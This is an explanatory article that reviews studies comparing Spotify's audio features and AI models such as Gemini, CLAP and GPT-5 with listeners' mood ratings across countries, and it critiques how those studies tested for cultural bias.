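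## How well do algorithms match listeners, and do they favour one country?

Lee and colleagues first pooled the ratings from all three countries and correlated them with Spotify's scores. Four moods had a matching Spotify feature: "energetic", "danceable", "sad" and "electronic". For these moods, the correlations with Spotify's scores were between 0.49 and 0.63, while the correlations between countries were above 0.93. Brazilian ratings therefore predict Korean ratings of how sad or energetic a song is much better than Spotify's scores do.

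If the scores follow a bell curve, a feature with a correlation of 0.49 to 0.63 agrees with listeners 66 to 72% of the time on which of two random songs is more energetic. Ratings from another country agree at least 88% of the time, and guessing would agree half the time. All these correlations are corrected for attenuation, so noisy ratings don't explain the gap between the features and the other country's ratings.

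### Why the match was only moderate

Part of the gap may arise because two of the listener ratings were paired with Spotify scores that measure something different, so even a perfect algorithm would not match them fully. Spotify has no sadness score, so the researchers paired "sad" with valence. But Spotify also gives low valence to angry tracks, which need not sound sad. The researchers paired "electronic" with acousticness because of ambiguities in translation. A rock song with electric guitars isn't acoustic, but few people would call it electronic.

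"Energetic" and "danceable" have direct counterparts, and their correlations fell in the same moderate range, so the pairing can't explain everything. Lee and colleagues suggested that algorithms might improve by using lyrics or qualities such as melodiousness. Lyrics are unlikely to be the main gap for these four moods, because few Brazilians understand Korean, yet their ratings agreed closely with Koreans' ratings across a set of songs that was one-third Korean.

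The features matched listeners better on unfamiliar songs than on familiar ones. The difference in correlation was 0.27 for energy (p < .001) and 0.16 for "electronic" (p = .02). The differences for "danceable" (0.13) and "sad" (0.10) were not significant. The researchers suggested that personal memories make people's judgments of familiar songs vary more. That fits poorly with their finding that Koreans agreed more about Korean songs, which they knew best. Familiar songs may also differ from unfamiliar ones in style, since they came mostly from the listener's own country or from the US.

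A later preprint, *Validating Spotify's 'Valence', 'Energy', and 'Danceability' Audio Features for Music Psychology Research*, compared Spotify's scores with ratings of 40 excerpts, each 20 to 30 seconds long, by 244 first-year students and members of the public. The match was strong for energy and moderate for valence, while danceability was not strongly related to the ratings. The match for valence was only moderate even though these participants rated valence rather than sadness, so pairing valence with "sad" was probably not the main problem in 2021. Forty songs are too few to rank the features precisely, because a correlation of 0.5 across 40 songs has a 95% interval of about 0.22 to 0.70.

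### Did the features favour one country?

Lee and colleagues then compared how well the features matched Brazilian, Korean and American ratings. They had expected the features to match American ratings best, but found no significant difference between any two countries. The p-values were above .20 with bootstrapping, which repeatedly resamples the data at random, and above .18 with a standard test for comparing correlations. They concluded that current algorithms can be a good substitute for human judgments and have no cultural bias, at least for pop music in industrialised societies.

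The abstract is worded more carefully and reports only that the algorithms showed no detectable bias. A non-significant difference doesn't show that the algorithms match listeners in two countries equally well. To show that, the researchers would have had to decide how large a difference would be harmless and show that the data rule out anything larger.

A rough calculation for 360 songs suggests that a difference of about 0.06 between a feature's correlations with the two countries' average ratings would just reach significance, and that the test would detect a difference of 0.09 about four times in five. This assumes that, before any correction, the feature correlates at 0.5 with each country's averages, and that the two countries' averages correlate at 0.75 with each other. In practice the differences would have to be somewhat larger, because only about 55 people represented each country.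 The study is therefore fairly good evidence against a large bias on these four moods, but it can't exclude a small one.

An algorithm could also pass this test by predicting everyone's ratings equally badly. It could pass even if it were less accurate for Brazilian songs than for American ones, as long as the gap was the same for all listeners.

The conclusion also extends to algorithms other than Spotify's, and some other audio software shows cultural disparities. *Cross-Cultural Bias in Mel-Scale Representations* (Chauhan and Pundhir, 2026) examined the mel scale, a standard way of dividing sound into frequency bands that researchers derived from Western listeners' pitch judgments around 1940. Software using the scale scored 72.4 out of 100 on classifying Western music and 56.7 on non-Western music.

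Those two scores are hard to compare, because the Western task was to recognise genres and the non-Western one was to recognise modes and rhythms such as ragas and makams. But when the researchers replaced the mel scale with a method that spaces frequency bands like musical notes, the non-Western score rose by 8.6 points and the Western score by only 0.5. The mel scale had apparently lost detail that mattered more for the non-Western task. This is a reason not to extend a result about Spotify to other systems, though it doesn't show that Spotify's mood scores are biased.

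### How much bias could the comparison have found?

If Americans and Koreans gave identical ratings, any algorithm would match both equally well, and no test could find a bias. Their ratings on these four moods were very similar but not identical, which leaves more room for bias than one might expect. If the ratings of two countries correlate at r₁, and a feature correlates at r₂ with the first country's ratings, its correlation with the second country's ratings must lie within

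r₁r₂ ± √((1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²))

This limit also made the three correlations for "dreamy" look doubtful. It follows from treating each set of scores as an arrow, so that the correlation between two sets is the cosine of the angle between their arrows. The angle between the feature and the second country's ratings can't be larger than the sum of the other two angles or smaller than their difference. With r₁ = 0.93 and r₂ = 0.60, the feature's correlation with the second country's ratings could be anywhere from 0.26 to 0.85.

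So the 2021 test could have found a bias, even a large one. But the extremes are unlikely, since the feature would have to track precisely the small part of one country's ratings that the other doesn't share. A more realistic case is an algorithm that has learned only from American ratings and matches Koreans only to the extent that they agree with Americans. Its expected match with Koreans is then r₁r₂, the middle of the range. The table applies this to a feature that matches one country at 0.60:

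| Agreement between the two countries | Lowest possible match with the second | Expected match with the second | Highest possible match with the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.93 (the minimum for the four tested moods) | 0.26 | 0.56 | 0.85 |
| 0.63 ("love", Brazil and South Korea) | −0.24 | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| 0.41 ("dreamy", Brazil and South Korea) | −0.48 | 0.25 | 0.98 |

For the moods tested, training an algorithm on one country alone would be expected to lower its match with listeners in the other by only about 0.04, which a test on 360 songs would probably miss. The drop could be 0.22 for "love" or 0.35 for "dreamy", which would be easy to detect. Spotify has no feature for either mood, so the comparison covered only moods on which this kind of bias would be small. Felt valence would also leave more room for bias, since Yurdum and colleagues found a median agreement between countries of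 only 0.70 for popular music.

New research teams can no longer easily extend the test to more songs or countries. On 27 November 2024, Spotify ended new applications' access to the audio features and to most 30-second previews, though applications that already had extended access kept it (*Introducing some changes to our Web API*, 2024). But Lee and colleagues published their ratings and song excerpts, so anyone can still test other algorithms on the 2021 songs.

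### Gemini and CLAP on GlobalMood

For GlobalMood, Lee and colleagues tested three versions of Gemini instead of Spotify's features. Gemini is Google's family of general-purpose models that process text, sound and images. They gave each version songs and asked it, in each of the five languages, to rate from 1 to 5 how well a song expressed a mood, much as they had asked the human participants. The average correlation with human ratings rose from 0.34 for Gemini 1.5 Flash to 0.42 for 2.0 Flash and 0.50 for 2.5 Pro. Giving 2.5 Pro ten examples of human ratings did not help (0.47).

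Gemini 1.5 Flash, the oldest version, did worst in Korean, at 0.27, while 2.0 Flash reached 0.42, the same as its average across languages. This looks like a bias that the newer version removed, but the cause is uncertain. Gemini 1.5 Flash may have predicted poorly how Koreans hear songs, or it may have processed the Korean mood words poorly.

Lee and colleagues wrote that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached human-level performance and matched the "theoretical upper bound" set by agreement among people. Their benchmark was split-half reliability, so Gemini matched the ratings roughly as well as a second panel of about eight people would. That is impressive, but it is not an upper bound, because the second panel's ratings are also noisy. A noise-free prediction could reach a correlation equal to the square root of the reliability. For the shared mood words, reliability averaged 0.43 to 0.48, so the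 upper bound is about 0.66 to 0.69, and Gemini still had room to improve.

The researchers also described Gemini's results as on par with Spotify's, citing the 2021 study. The figures are not directly comparable, because the 2021 correlations are corrected for attenuation and Gemini's are not. In the 2021 study, reliability on the relevant moods was above 0.64, so the correction raised correlations by a quarter at most. GlobalMood's reliability is lower, so the same correction would raise Gemini's correlations by about half, bringing Gemini 2.5 Pro to roughly 0.72 to 0.76, ahead of all four Spotify features. But the songs, moods and countries also differ, so a fair comparison would test both systems on the same songs.

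CLAP, an openly available model, works differently. It turns a recording and a word into two lists of numbers and measures how similar the lists are. Used zero-shot (without any examples or further training), it correlated with human ratings at only 0.08. Lee and colleagues then fine-tuned it on 1,000 GlobalMood songs and tested it on the other 180. They put the ratings into the training text by repeating words, so a song with an average "calm" rating of 3 had the word "calm" three times. They also made ten altered versions of each song by changing its pitch or loudness or adding noise. The average correlation rose to 0.31:

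| Language | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 0.11 | 0.46 |
| Spanish | 0.04 | 0.32 |
| Korean | 0.06 | 0.32 |
| French | 0.07 | 0.17 |

The averages imply that fine-tuning raised CLAP's score for English from about 0.12 to 0.28, a larger gain than in French, although the paper emphasises the gains outside English. They also imply that before fine-tuning, CLAP matched English speakers only slightly better than speakers of other languages. Its low scores therefore reflect a general weakness at judging mood more than a preference for American listeners.

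The paper gives z-values for these gains that range from 0.10 for French to 0.39 for Arabic. These are differences between transformed correlations, which have to be divided by their standard error to test for significance. Without that step, all the gains would look far from significant. If each language's figure is treated as a single correlation across 180 songs, the results are about 3.6 for Arabic, 2.7 for Spanish, 2.6 for Korean and 1.0 for French. Values above 1.96 are significant, so the French gain could be chance.

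In a control experiment, the team machine-translated all the non-English mood words into English before fine-tuning. The average correlation was only 0.13, and the researchers concluded that the gains came from culturally specific information, not just from more data. But the intervals overlap, running from −0.05 to 0.32 with translated words and from 0.19 to 0.44 with the originals. Training on the original words may also have taught the model ordinary vocabulary. A model that has seen little Korean text must first learn that "슬픈" means "sad", even if Koreans and Americans hear sadness in the same songs.

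### What newer models can do

*Predicting Music Valence and Arousal via Textual and Multimodal In-Context Learning* (Dai, Tan and Yang, 2026) tested GPT-5 and Qwen3-Omni on 60 Western pop songs, each rated by 40 people. Qwen3-Omni was given the recordings, while GPT-5 was given the lyrics and another model's written descriptions of the sound. The researchers measured accuracy with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions as accurate as always guessing the average, and negative for worse ones.

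Without examples, both models predicted arousal well (0.70 for GPT-5 and 0.76 for Qwen3-Omni) but not valence (−0.80 and 0.04). The team then gave them rated Chinese pop songs as examples, along with a first estimate from a small model trained on such songs. With 80 examples, GPT-5 reached 0.43 for valence and 0.87 for arousal. Qwen3-Omni's best valence score was 0.35, with ten examples.

A correlation is always at least as large as the square root of a positive R², so GPT-5's predictions correlated with the ratings at 0.65 or more for valence and about 0.93 or more for arousal. The moderate match reported in 2021 is therefore out of date for arousal, at least on this small set of songs. Unlike correlation, R² penalises predictions that are too high or too spread out, so the initial −0.80 doesn't mean that GPT-5 put the songs in the wrong order. Examples can help correct such errors by showing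 a model how people use the rating scale, which may be partly why they helped so much here and not in the GlobalMood test.

The small model, trained only on Chinese pop, predicted arousal equally well in Chinese and Western songs (0.78 for both), but its score for valence fell from 0.43 for Chinese songs to 0.11 for Western ones. This fits the finding that listeners in different countries agreed more on arousal than on valence. However, three experts had rated the Chinese songs, while larger panels had rated the Western ones.

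Two benchmarks from 2026 cover far more musical traditions. *Voices of Civilizations* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) has 1,190 multiple-choice questions about 380 mostly traditional songs in 38 languages. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 62% of the mood questions correctly from the recording alone, whether the questions were in English or in the song's language. It got 40% right when given only noise, so part of its score came from good guessing. It got 89% right with a background document about the song.

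However, the correct answers were based on documents that Gemini itself had written from web sources, rather than on listeners' ratings. A song may be described as mournful in accounts of its history even if most people would hear it as calm. Accuracy also varied widely between languages and tended to be higher for those with plenty of training data. But each language had only about 21 questions, excluding those on identifying the language, so a score of 70% has a margin of error of about 20 points either way.

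Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *UNIVERSE*, followed this by testing models on 5,042 questions about folk music, including its rhythm and cultural origin. Qwen3.5-Omni-plus answered 74% correctly and Gemini 3 Flash 71%, while the open models scored between 34% and 54% without extra training. Gemini 3 Flash did better on Korean music (78%) than on music in the languages of China (68%). The team also gave two of the open models extra training and found no significant link, across 25 languages, between the number of training examples in a language and accuracy on its music. The correlations ranged from 0.04 to 0.37, but with so few languages, only one above about 0.40 would have been significant, so more examples may still help somewhat.
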